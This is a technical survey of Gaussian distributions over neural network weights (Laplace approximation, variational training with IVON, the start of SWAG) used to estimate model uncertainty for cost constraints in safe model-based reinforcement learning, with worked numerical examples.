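# Gaussian distributions over neural network weights for safety constraints in reinforcement learning

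## Safety constraints, model uncertainty and distributions over weights

In reinforcement learning, a controller, or agent, acts on a system, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. If the system is a robot or a turbine, some actions can cause damage, so designers also set a safety limit, for instance on how often the robot may touch an obstacle. Many agents check their plans against that limit using a neural network that predicts each plan's outcome. The network learns from limited data, so its predictions can be wrong. One remedy is to replace the network's single set of trained weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, with a Gaussian distribution over weights. The agent then draws several networks from this distribution and chooses plans that stay within the limit even according to the networks that predict the most harm.

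Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a small quadrotor to fly past an obstacle using camera images. In simulation, a network took a 16-by-16-pixel grey image and a proposed sequence of velocity commands, and estimated the probability of a collision. A planner compared 190 straight paths at different angles and speeds, chose the best-scoring one, executed its first step and planned again. If the quadrotor met an obstacle unlike anything in its training data, the network might return 2 per cent for a path on which the true chance of a crash was 60 per cent, and the planner would take that path at full speed. An ordinary predictor can make this error because its outputs are unreliable for inputs far from the training data.

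Kahn and colleagues trained 50 networks on resampled copies of the data, randomly switched off some of the units in each, and raised the predicted collision risk wherever the outputs disagreed. Without this correction, the drone approached its target speed of 0.5 metres per second but hit the obstacle at high speed during training. The correction made these collisions slower, though a large correction also slowed learning. To test whether any added penalty would have made the drone cautious, they replaced the disagreement with a constant. Small constants did not improve safety, and the only one large enough to help made the drone much worse at its task. On a real model car, the correction reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by a modest 13 per cent, over only two runs per setting. None of these networks had Gaussian weights, which are another way to estimate the uncertainty in a network's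 predictions.

### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state of the system a probability distribution over actions. After each action the system moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its dynamics P, and the agent receives two numbers. The reward r measures progress on the task, and the cost c measures harm. Over an episode of T steps, the two expected totals are

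J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T]

where the expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the randomness in P. A constrained Markov decision process is the problem

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The number d is the cost budget, the largest expected total cost allowed per episode. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to explain the method.

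*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this form to the cost c having the same mathematical structure as the reward r. For any fixed λ, r − λc is itself a reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it while a second procedure adjusts λ until the policy's cost is within the budget.

The simplest cost is an indicator: c equals 1 when the state belongs to a set of harmful states, such as those in which the robot touches an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. J_c(π) then adds up the probability of being in a harmful state at each step, which is the expected number of harmful steps in an episode. The probability of at least one harmful step can never exceed this number, since every episode with any harm in it contributes at least one step to the count. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most one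 episode in twenty contains a collision. (The guarantee needs the plain count. Many algorithms shrink later costs by a discount factor, and a discounted count can fall below the true probability.)

The inequality holds in only one direction, so two robots with the same expected cost can have very different chances of a collision. Suppose one robot hits an obstacle in one episode out of a hundred and stays pressed against it for 50 steps, while another touches an obstacle for a single step in every second episode. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, but the second is fifty times as likely to have a collision in a given episode. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes the indicator constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. This probability is limited only if the budget is below one. The paper's experiments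 use a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, which permits a collision in every episode if each harmful step costs one.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a stricter definition, which requires the whole trajectory to stay inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper shows that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply this requirement but is not equivalent to it. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions that cap the total cost of every episode with probability one, or the cost of every step. The 1 − δ requirement is hard to optimise directly, so some methods use the expected count as a conservative substitute.

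### Learning with a model

A model-free agent learns its policy from experience on the real system. A model-based agent first fits a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward and cost, from the current state and action. It then improves its policy on rollouts, which are sequences of states simulated with the world model, uses that policy to collect more real data, and refits the model. This takes fewer real trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched two leading model-free algorithms on a simulated running robot, using 8 times fewer samples than one and 125 times fewer than the other. Needing fewer real trials makes training safer when each one can break something, and collisions in rollouts cause no damage.

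The drawback is that the agent can check the budget only inside its model. The constraint applies to J_c(π, P), the expected cost under the real dynamics, but the agent computes J_c(π, θ), the expected cost under a world model with weights θ. Searching over many policies also makes the gap worse than a typical prediction error would suggest, because the search favours policies that appear to have high reward and whose cost the model happens to underestimate. As and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the model's inaccuracies. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, warn that a drastic error at a single transition can make an entire policy useless.

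### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, which more data does not remove. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right. A robot that sees only her path so far cannot predict which way she will turn, however many pedestrians it has observed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, and more data can reduce it. For example, a robot trained only on cooperative pedestrians makes unreliable predictions when it meets an uncooperative one on a personal vehicle.

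Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the choice of model or input features. If the robot's camera also recorded which way the pedestrian was looking, part of the uncertainty about her turn would become resolvable with data.

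Within a fixed model the split has an exact form. Let y be the outcome to predict, x the input, D the data and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Depeweg and colleagues write

epistemic part = H(y | x, D) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ).

The first term is the total uncertainty after averaging over all plausible weights. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right weights were known. Suppose two networks are equally plausible and each predicts a 50 per cent chance of collision. The total entropy is one bit and the entropy within each network is also one bit, so the epistemic part is zero. Suppose instead that one network predicts a certain collision and the other predicts certain safety. The averaged prediction is still 50 per cent and the total entropy still one bit, but each network's entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. An agent that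 uses only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish these cases, even though in the second the true probability of collision is either zero or one.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the formula on a toy problem with 750 data points clustered around three input values and noise that varied with the input. Epistemic uncertainty was higher between the clusters, where data were scarce, as it should be.

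### Three different Gaussians

The word "Gaussian" attaches to several objects in this field, and they do different jobs.

A network can output a Gaussian over next states. It has one fixed weight vector, and for each state and action it returns a mean μ and a covariance Σ instead of a single guess. Training minimises, summed over observed transitions,

(μ − s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − s′) + log det Σ

where s′ is the next state that occurred. The squared miss counts for less when the predicted spread is wide, and the second term penalises wide spreads, so the network learns how noisy each part of the data is. Far from the data neither term applies any pressure, and the predicted variance there is arbitrary. Chua and colleagues caution that such a network "should not be confused with Bayesian inference": it captures aleatoric uncertainty only. The confusion is common all the same. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement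 Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) applies the label "BNN", for Bayesian neural network, to networks of exactly this sort, each with a single weight vector fitted by maximum likelihood.

A Gaussian weight distribution treats the network's weights θ as random. Each draw is a complete network, and the disagreement between several draws' predictions for the same input measures epistemic uncertainty. Each drawn network may also output a Gaussian over next states, in which case the system represents both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The distribution of predictions across draws is usually not Gaussian even though the weights are, because the network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights.

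A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, usually defined without a weight vector, in which the function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs. Gaussian processes learn quickly from little data, but Chua and colleagues report that they scale poorly to many dimensions and that common kernels are poorly suited to abrupt dynamics, such as a robot's foot striking the ground. As a neural network's layers grow infinitely wide, the distribution over functions defined by its random weights approaches a Gaussian process.

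### The posterior and the predictive average

A distribution over weights should reflect the data, and Bayes' rule states how. Start with a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before training. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the observed data. The posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have been taken into account, is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), with p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′.

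To predict an outcome y for a new input x, average the predictions of all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) write in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that the posterior encodes epistemic uncertainty and the likelihood encodes aleatoric uncertainty.

For any single θ, the numerator is easy to compute by running the network over the data to get their probability, then multiplying by the prior. The denominator is hard because it integrates over every possible network. This integral has a closed form when predictions are linear in the weights and all the noise is Gaussian, but a neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights. Enumerating the networks is also infeasible. In the drone's collision predictor, the connections from 256 pixels to a first layer of 40 units already make 10,240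 weights, so trying just two values for each would mean evaluating 2^10,240 networks, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The predictive average is a second integral over the same space and is no easier to compute.

The posterior also has many peaks. Reordering the 40 units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the network's function, so every good set of weights has an enormous number of equally good copies. Other functions that fit the data about equally well add more peaks. A single Gaussian can cover the area around one peak.

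The Gaussian method accepts this and replaces p(θ | D) with N(μ, Σ), where μ is now a vector of average weights and Σ a covariance matrix over weights. It then draws S weight vectors and uses their plain average in place of the integral:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_S)].

Drawing more samples reduces the averaging error but not the error from approximating the posterior with a Gaussian. A full covariance matrix is also difficult to handle because of its size, with about 52 million distinct entries for those 10,240 weights. Depeweg and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which treats every weight as independent of the others.

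### What "Bayesian neural network" means

A Bayesian neural network is any network whose weights have a probability distribution obtained by Bayesian inference, exactly or approximately. A Gaussian is one way to approximate this distribution, called the posterior, so "Gaussian weights" and "Bayesian neural networks" are not competing methods. The Gaussian's mean and covariance may come from the curvature of the loss (the Laplace approximation), from variational training, or from the weights that training passes through (SWAG). A Gaussian prior is a common starting assumption, but it does not make the posterior Gaussian.

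The Gaussian should be compared with other approximations to the same posterior. One is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through weight space so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It doesn't need p(D), which cancels when two points are compared. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that such sampling now takes about as long as the initial training once each chain has a good starting point, and they cite successes on networks of 11 to 73 million weights. They are advocates of sampling, and most of their evidence comes from image classification, not control. Still, the old argument that only a Gaussian is computationally practical has weakened for networks of moderate size. Gillis and Trappenberg add that compute-intensive reference runs show that approximations that need less compute often differ substantially from the true posterior.

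*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) finds no discussion in the literature of how close an approximation must be to count as Bayesian. Calling a safety method "Bayesian" therefore guarantees nothing about the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

### Which network carries the distribution

An agent may contain several networks, and the designer chooses which of them gets random weights. The choice decides what the uncertainty is about.

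In a world model, each draw of the weights is one hypothesis about how the system behaves. Simulating a whole rollout with the same draw shows what would happen if that hypothesis were true, and gives a total cost to compare with the budget. Depeweg et al. and As et al. both place their Gaussian over the world model's weights. In LAMBDA, the algorithm from As et al., the other networks have fixed weights.

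A cost critic is a network that estimates total future cost from a state. Random weights in the critic represent uncertainty about that total directly, without a rollout, but the total depends on the policy, so the estimate goes out of date whenever the policy changes. A collision predictor, like the drone's, estimates only the chance of a crash within the next few steps of a given plan. It needs labelled collisions but no simulation of the full state. Lütjens and colleagues used one to avoid pedestrians, with bootstrapping and dropout instead of Gaussian weights.

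The policy's weights can also have a distribution. This differs from LAMBDA's "Gaussian" policy, which uses a single weight vector and outputs a Gaussian over actions. Random policy weights would give several policies that disagree about what to do. That disagreement is harder to turn into a safety limit, because the choice of action reflects several aims. Lütjens and colleagues preferred a collision predictor for this reason, since uncertainty about a robot's best action mixes doubt about collisions with doubt about its other goals.

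## Fitting the Gaussian by curvature or by variational training

The Laplace approximation constructs a Gaussian over the weights after ordinary training. Its mean is the trained weight vector, and its covariance comes from how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from that vector. Variational training instead learns the mean and covariance together from the first step.

### The Laplace approximation

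Let L(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ), the negative logarithm of the numerator in Bayes' rule. Ordinary training usually minimises a function of this form already. Squared error is the first term if the noise is Gaussian, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is the second term if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. Training therefore ends near a weight vector θ* at a local peak of the posterior. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, expand L around that point to second order:

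L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. The gradient ∇L is zero at a minimum, so the middle term vanishes. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), which gives

p(θ | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)).

This is the formula for a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. We don't need to compute the intractable denominator p(D), because the covariance alone determines a Gaussian's normalizing constant. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and large in directions where the loss is flat.

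A model with one weight shows the arithmetic. Let y = wx plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, let the prior on w have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the data are two observations, at x = 1 and x = 2. Then

L(w) = [(y₁ − w)² + (y₂ − 2w)²] / (2 × 0.25) + w²/2 + constant.

The second derivative is (1 + 4)/0.25 from the data plus 1 from the prior, or 21, so the posterior variance is 1/21 and the standard deviation of w is about 0.22. The prediction at x = 3 is 3w, so its epistemic standard deviation is 3 × 0.22, or about 0.65. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives a total standard deviation of about 0.82. With a hundred observations at each of the two inputs, the second derivative would be 2,001 and the epistemic standard deviation would fall to about 0.07, while the noise standard deviation would stay at 0.5.

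The observed outputs y₁ and y₂ affect the mean but not the variance. If the true relation were curved, the line could miss both observations badly and the variance would still be 1/21. The Gaussian describes uncertainty about the weights of the chosen model, not about whether the model has the right form.

The result is exact in this example because L is a quadratic function of w. In a neural network, L is not quadratic, so the Gaussian is an approximation that comes from stopping the expansion at the second-order term. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) therefore treats the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution. The procedure needs no change to training, so an engineer can apply it to a network that someone else trained.

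### Keeping the curvature positive

The Hessian of a real network can have negative curvature in some directions, and inverting it would then produce negative variances. To see where the negative part comes from, take one observation y, a network with a single output f, and noise variance σ². Write g for the gradient of f with respect to the weights. The observation's contribution to the Hessian is

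g gᵀ/σ² + (f − y) ∇²f/σ².

The first term is non-negative in every direction. The second can have either sign, since it multiplies the prediction error by the network's own curvature. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix drops the second term and sums the first over the data.

Consider a tiny network f = uvx with two weights, and one observation x = 1, y = 1 with noise variance 1. Suppose training stops early at u = v = 0.5. In the direction where both weights rise together, the data's contribution to the Hessian has curvature −0.25, so a weak prior leaves the total negative. The Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is 0.5. In the direction where u rises as v falls it is zero, because the product uv does not change to first order. Adding the prior's precision, one over its variance s², makes every direction positive:

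Σ = (G + I/s²)⁻¹

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is still the working definition in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026). Unfinished training is common in reinforcement learning, since the agent keeps refitting its networks to new data, and as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) points out, G has no negative directions even at poorly trained weights.

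Dropping the term is justified if it is zero, which happens when every prediction error is zero or the network is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, reject the first justification because a network with no errors on noisy data has overfitted. They adopt the second by replacing the network with its linear approximation at θ*, for which G is the exact curvature. This affects how the Gaussian should be used for prediction.

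Many papers use the Fisher information matrix instead. Computing it means sampling outcomes from the network's own predictions, taking the gradient of each outcome's log probability, and averaging the product of each gradient with its transpose. For the usual loss functions, it equals G. The "empirical Fisher" is a different matrix that uses the observed outcomes rather than sampled ones. In image tests by Daxberger and colleagues, the empirical Fisher was better at detecting unfamiliar images, and the Gauss-Newton matrix gave better predictions on familiar ones.

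### A covariance too large to store

A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 units has a million weights, so its full covariance matrix has 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The matrix is symmetric, which halves the storage, but inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to small networks in 1992, and it fell out of favour as networks grew. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) dates its revival to 2018, when Ritter and colleagues introduced a compressed form of the curvature.

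The compression that takes the least memory and computation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix and inverts each entry separately. The million-weight layer needs a million variances, or 4 megabytes. To draw a network, the program adds to each weight an independent random number with that weight's standard deviation. This method discards all correlations between weights, which can be a serious problem for safety.

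Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two sensors that always agreed during training, with readings (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the same noise and prior as before. The curvature matrix has 21 in both diagonal entries and 20 in the other two. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but give no information about their difference. If the sensors later disagree and read (3, −3), the full covariance gives an epistemic standard deviation of √18, about 4.2. The diagonal version gives only 0.93, so it is overconfident on a kind of input the robot has never seen. It assigns each weight a variance of 1/21 and ignores the fact that errors in one weight can offset errors in the other. On a familiar kind of input, (3, 3), the diagonal version is too cautious, giving 0.93 when the correct value is 0.66.

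The form that Ritter and colleagues used is the Kronecker factorisation, which describes each layer with two smaller matrices. One, V, records how the layer's inputs vary together across the data. The other, U, does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. The covariance between two weights is then a product of two numbers, one for the pair of inputs they start from and one for the pair of outputs they lead to:

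Cov(weight from i to k, weight from j to l) = (V⁻¹)ᵢⱼ × (U⁻¹)ₖₗ.

For the layer of a million weights, both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000 and together take 8 megabytes. To draw a sample, the program fills a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix E with independent standard normal numbers and computes

W = W* + U^(−1/2) E V^(−1/2).

The Kronecker form discards all correlations between layers. It keeps correlations within a layer, but approximates an average of products by a product of averages. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) describes this step as exact only for a single data point. Both weights of the two-sensor model are in one layer, so a Kronecker covariance can represent offsetting errors in them, which a diagonal covariance cannot.

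Adding the prior is also difficult, because the sum of a Kronecker product and the prior precision is not a Kronecker product. A common shortcut, damping, adds the square root of the prior precision to each factor. For example, the prior precision might be 1, and some direction might have an output factor of 9 but an input factor of 0 because no training example activated that combination of inputs. The correct precision is 0 × 9 + 1 = 1, but the damped precision is (0 + 1) × (9 + 1) = 10, which makes the variance in that direction ten times too small. Immer and colleagues warn that damping can distort the posterior, and they use an eigendecomposition of the two factors to add the prior exactly.

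Daxberger and colleagues compared full, Kronecker and diagonal covariances on a convolutional network small enough to compute all three, trained to classify pictures of clothing. Accuracy was nearly the same, between 89.4 and 89.9 per cent. They also scored how well the uncertainty separated clothing from pictures of digits and letters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The full covariance scored 0.876, the Kronecker 0.836 and the diagonal 0.832. Test accuracy did not reflect this difference, so it is a poor guide to choosing a covariance for a safety constraint.

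The last-layer form puts a Gaussian over only the final layer's weights and keeps all earlier layers at their trained weights. The earlier layers compute features, which the final layer maps linearly to outputs. A final layer from 1,000 features to 10 state variables has 10,000 weights, and even its full covariance Σ takes only 400 megabytes. To draw a sample, the program finds a matrix C with CCᵀ = Σ, multiplies it by a vector of standard normal numbers and adds the result to the trained final-layer weights. It computes the features only once per input, however many networks it draws. This form ignores uncertainty about the features, so a strange state gets the same uncertainty as a familiar one if both have the same feature values. Daxberger and colleagues still recommend it, with a Kronecker covariance, as the default for networks that are already trained, because in their image tests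 it usually outperformed a Gaussian over all weights and added almost no overhead.

Other methods keep only a few directions in weight space, such as those of highest curvature or, in SWAG, directions taken from the weights visited during training.

The prior variance s² needs as much care as the choice of matrix. In directions that the data do not constrain, the posterior variance equals the prior variance, so s² sets the uncertainty there. A common way to choose s² is to maximise the probability of held-out data. Daxberger and colleagues report that Kristiadi and colleagues found this tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers, since the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data.

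### Predicting with a linearised network

Drawing weights is one way to turn the Gaussian into an uncertainty about outputs. Another is to replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

where g is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, θ*) and variance gᵀΣg, without any sampling. In the one-weight model g = x = 3, and the formula gives 3 × (1/21) × 3, which is the same 0.65 squared as before. The network stays nonlinear in x; the approximation is linear only in the weights. The price is a gradient for every output at every new input.

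Linearising the network often improves predictions substantially, even though it adds an approximation. Immer and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into ten classes and fitted a Kronecker-factored Gaussian to its weights. The trained network alone classified 80.9 per cent of test images correctly. Averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the Gaussian reduced accuracy to 21.7 per cent, not far above guessing. Using the same Gaussian with the linearised network gave 81.4 per cent.

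The network f = uvx shows how this happens. Suppose plenty of data have established that y = x, and training has settled at u = v = 1. If u rises by a small amount and v falls by the same amount, the product barely changes. The Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is zero, so the Gaussian gives it the full prior variance, say 1. Now move a distance t in that direction. The linearised network still predicts a slope of 1 for any t, but the real slope is

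(1 + t/√2)(1 − t/√2) = 1 − t²/2.

At t = 2 the slope is −1, the opposite of the slope in all the data, and about one draw in twenty is at least that far from the center. The average slope over many draws is about one half. The true posterior avoids this problem because it follows the curve uv = 1, while a Gaussian spreads along a straight line that leaves the curve.

Large networks have many such directions, and Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) trace the underfitting to them in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and block negative ones, doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged. The Gaussian gives changes of this kind the variance of the prior, and sampling them leads to wrong predictions in the full network. As evidence, Roy and colleagues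 added training data while keeping the number of weights fixed. This reduces the number of unconstrained directions, and the underfitting became milder. Their remedy is to draw each sample in many small steps, recomputing the curvature along the way. The linearised prediction corresponds to taking a single step.

Damping can also hide the problem. When Immer and colleagues damped the covariance, the accuracy of the sampled networks recovered to 80.8 per cent because the samples stayed closer to the trained weights. This is a doubtful fix for a safety method, since it works by shrinking the uncertainty. Linearisation can also worsen calibration. On the same photographs, the linearised predictions had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.084, against 0.066 for the trained network alone. A version that computed the same model as a Gaussian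 process on 3,200 training images had an error of 0.017, and Immer and colleagues attribute this improvement to its use of the full covariance.

### Variational training

Variational training chooses a family of Gaussians q = N(μ, Σ) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It minimises

F(q) = average over θ drawn from q of [−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is smaller when networks drawn from q fit the data better. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the prior p, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. This second term stops the Gaussian from collapsing onto one weight vector. F differs from the divergence between q and the true posterior only by log p(D), which does not depend on q, so minimising F brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows.

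In the one-weight model, the terms of F that depend on the variance v of q are 10v from the data and ½v − ½ log v from the prior. Setting the derivative to zero gives 10 + ½ = 1/(2v), so v = 1/21. The Laplace approximation gives the same variance because the posterior is exactly Gaussian. The two can differ when the loss is not quadratic, because Laplace uses the curvature at a single point, while F averages the loss over q.

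The average in F has no closed form for a network, so training estimates it with samples. A random draw is not something one can differentiate, so the program writes each weight as

θᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ εᵢ, with εᵢ a standard normal number.

The randomness is now in εᵢ, and θᵢ is an ordinary function of μᵢ and σᵢ. If the loss has slope gᵢ with respect to the sampled weight, it has slope gᵢ with respect to μᵢ and gᵢεᵢ with respect to σᵢ. Each training step draws new values of ε, runs the sampled network on a batch of data and adjusts μ and σ.

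Almost all large-scale versions assume independent weights, so Σ is diagonal. This doubles the number of quantities to train, whereas a full covariance would bring back the storage problem. Independence makes the fit too narrow, because the divergence from q to the posterior is large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but small when q misses a region the posterior covers. If two weights can vary widely only together, the posterior is long and narrow, and a Gaussian with independent weights must shrink to fit its width. For the two-sensor model, variational training gives each weight a variance of 1/21, while the correct variance is 21/41, about ten times larger. Immer and colleagues cite experiments by Foong and colleagues in which linearised Laplace gave better uncertainty between two clusters of data than the independent variational fit did, which matters for a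 robot that has explored two rooms but not the corridor between them.

### Scaling results

Early variational methods worked on small networks and fell behind as networks grew, partly because the sampled gradients were noisy. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, changed this with an optimiser named IVON. At each step it draws weights θ from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by (θ − μ)/σ². On average this product equals the curvature of the loss: where the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to grow in the direction in which θ has strayed from the mean, and the product is positive. IVON keeps a running average h of the product and sets

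σ² = 1 / (n(h + δ))

where n is normally the number of training examples and δ plays the part of the prior. The variance is again an inverse curvature, but the program learns it during training.

Shen and colleagues used variational training on GPT-2, a language model with 773 million weights. Training took nearly the same amount of computation as with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and the model predicted the next word slightly better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent with AdamW to 77.5 per cent. AdamW is a weak baseline there, since plain stochastic gradient descent reached 76.6 per cent. Averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks cut the calibration error to 0.022, from 0.035 with the mean weights alone. Much of the benefit therefore requires running many networks at prediction time.

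*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies how the random perturbations in variational training push the weights towards flatter regions of the loss. This could improve predictions even if the Gaussian were a poor match to the posterior, so better accuracy does not show that the variances are right.

Later work has applied IVON to other large models, with compromises. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) trained models that answer questions about images and may decline when unsure, which is similar to a safety limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) fitted the Gaussian to all weights only in its smaller language models, and to a small set of added weights in the larger ones. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) used IVON in reinforcement learning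 to make a model try more varied outputs. It adjusts n to control the noise, and by the formula above, halving n doubles every variance. An engineer who tunes n for reward can therefore no longer use the spread to measure how much uncertainty the data leave about the weights.

The worst reported result comes from a small network. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) ran IVON on a network of 83 weights with 200 training examples. Even after a search over 160 settings, 14 of 20 runs ended in invalid numbers. The paper promotes a competing method, and it used the whole dataset at every step, whereas IVON's earlier successes used batches. But a dynamics model for a robot may also be small and start with few observations, so IVON's success on GPT-2 is only weak evidence that it would work there.

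Laplace approximations have also been scaled to larger networks, mostly by restricting the Gaussian to part of the weight space. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) fitted a Kronecker-factored, linearised version to an image network with 25 million weights. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) still called the full computation intractable and worked in a small subspace of the weights. *laplax* (2025) provides a software library with both sampled and linearised predictions, so a user can easily check whether the two disagree.

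### Use in learned dynamics models

*Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2016) fitted a Gaussian over the weights of a neural dynamics model, the part of a world model that predicts the next state, and trained policies on that model. It minimised an α-divergence, one of a family of mismatch measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a limiting case, and gave the network an extra random input to represent influences that the sensors did not record. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* still lists variational inference as a way to fit Bayesian dynamics networks, along with probabilistic backpropagation, which updates means and variances without sampling.

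Gaussians over only the last layer's weights suit dynamics models because they avoid the choice between sampling and linearising. The network is linear in its final-layer weights, so a sampled network and its linearised version are identical, and the agent can use one sample for a whole rollout. With a Gaussian over all weights, the agent would have to either use sampled networks that may fit badly or compute a linearised prediction at every step of every rollout.

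In *Investigating Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scannell, Solin and Pajarinen tried the last-layer form on a cart that must swing up and balance a pendulum. Their network had four hidden layers of ten units. In plots, its uncertainty rose away from the states the cart had visited, as a Gaussian process's did. They compared the plots by eye on a toy problem and did not test whether the uncertainty led to safer control.

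The fixed features remain the weak point, and d'Aquino Hilt (2023), in *Statistical Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes one remedy. It limits the norm of each hidden layer's weight matrix so that distant inputs keep distinct features, then passes these features through random sine and cosine functions to approximate a Gaussian process. Because the number of functions is fixed, enough data will tightly determine their weights, which can make the model overconfident even in regions where it has no data. Adding functions delays this but takes more computation.

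Features also change as the agent learns. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) placed a Bayesian linear dynamics model on the features of a network that estimated future reward, and those features changed at every update. A covariance computed for the old features is of little use for the new ones, so a last-layer Laplace fit needs another pass over the data after each retraining. Variational training updates its variances continually, but they can also lag behind a changing network.

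More data can make uncertainty estimates misleading. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) applied a Laplace approximation to the internal state of a recurrent agent, which accumulates evidence about its current task. It tested the agent on a five-armed bandit (a choice among five uncertain payoffs) and a five-by-five grid. In the variant that gave the most informative estimates, the variances shrank steadily even though the agent did not settle on a stable answer. A safety constraint based on those variances would have relaxed over time whether or not the agent's estimates had improved.

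## Fitting the Gaussian to the path of training (SWAG)

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They continue to train a network that already fits its data, record its weights along the way, and fit a Gaussian to them. SWAG needs neither the curvature matrix used in the Laplace approximation nor the special training procedure used in variational training. LAMBDA uses a modified version of SWAG for its world model.

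### The algorithm

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the loss from a small random batch of data and moves the weights a short way downhill. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Engineers usually lower η towards the end of training so that the weights settle. SWAG holds it constant and fairly high, so the weights keep wandering around a region of low loss. At regular intervals, typically once per epoch (one pass through the data), the program takes a snapshot θᵢ of the weights and does three things:

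1. It updates the running average of the weights, θ̄.
2. It updates the running average of each weight's square.
3. It stores the deviation θᵢ − θ̄ and discards the oldest one if it already holds K of them.

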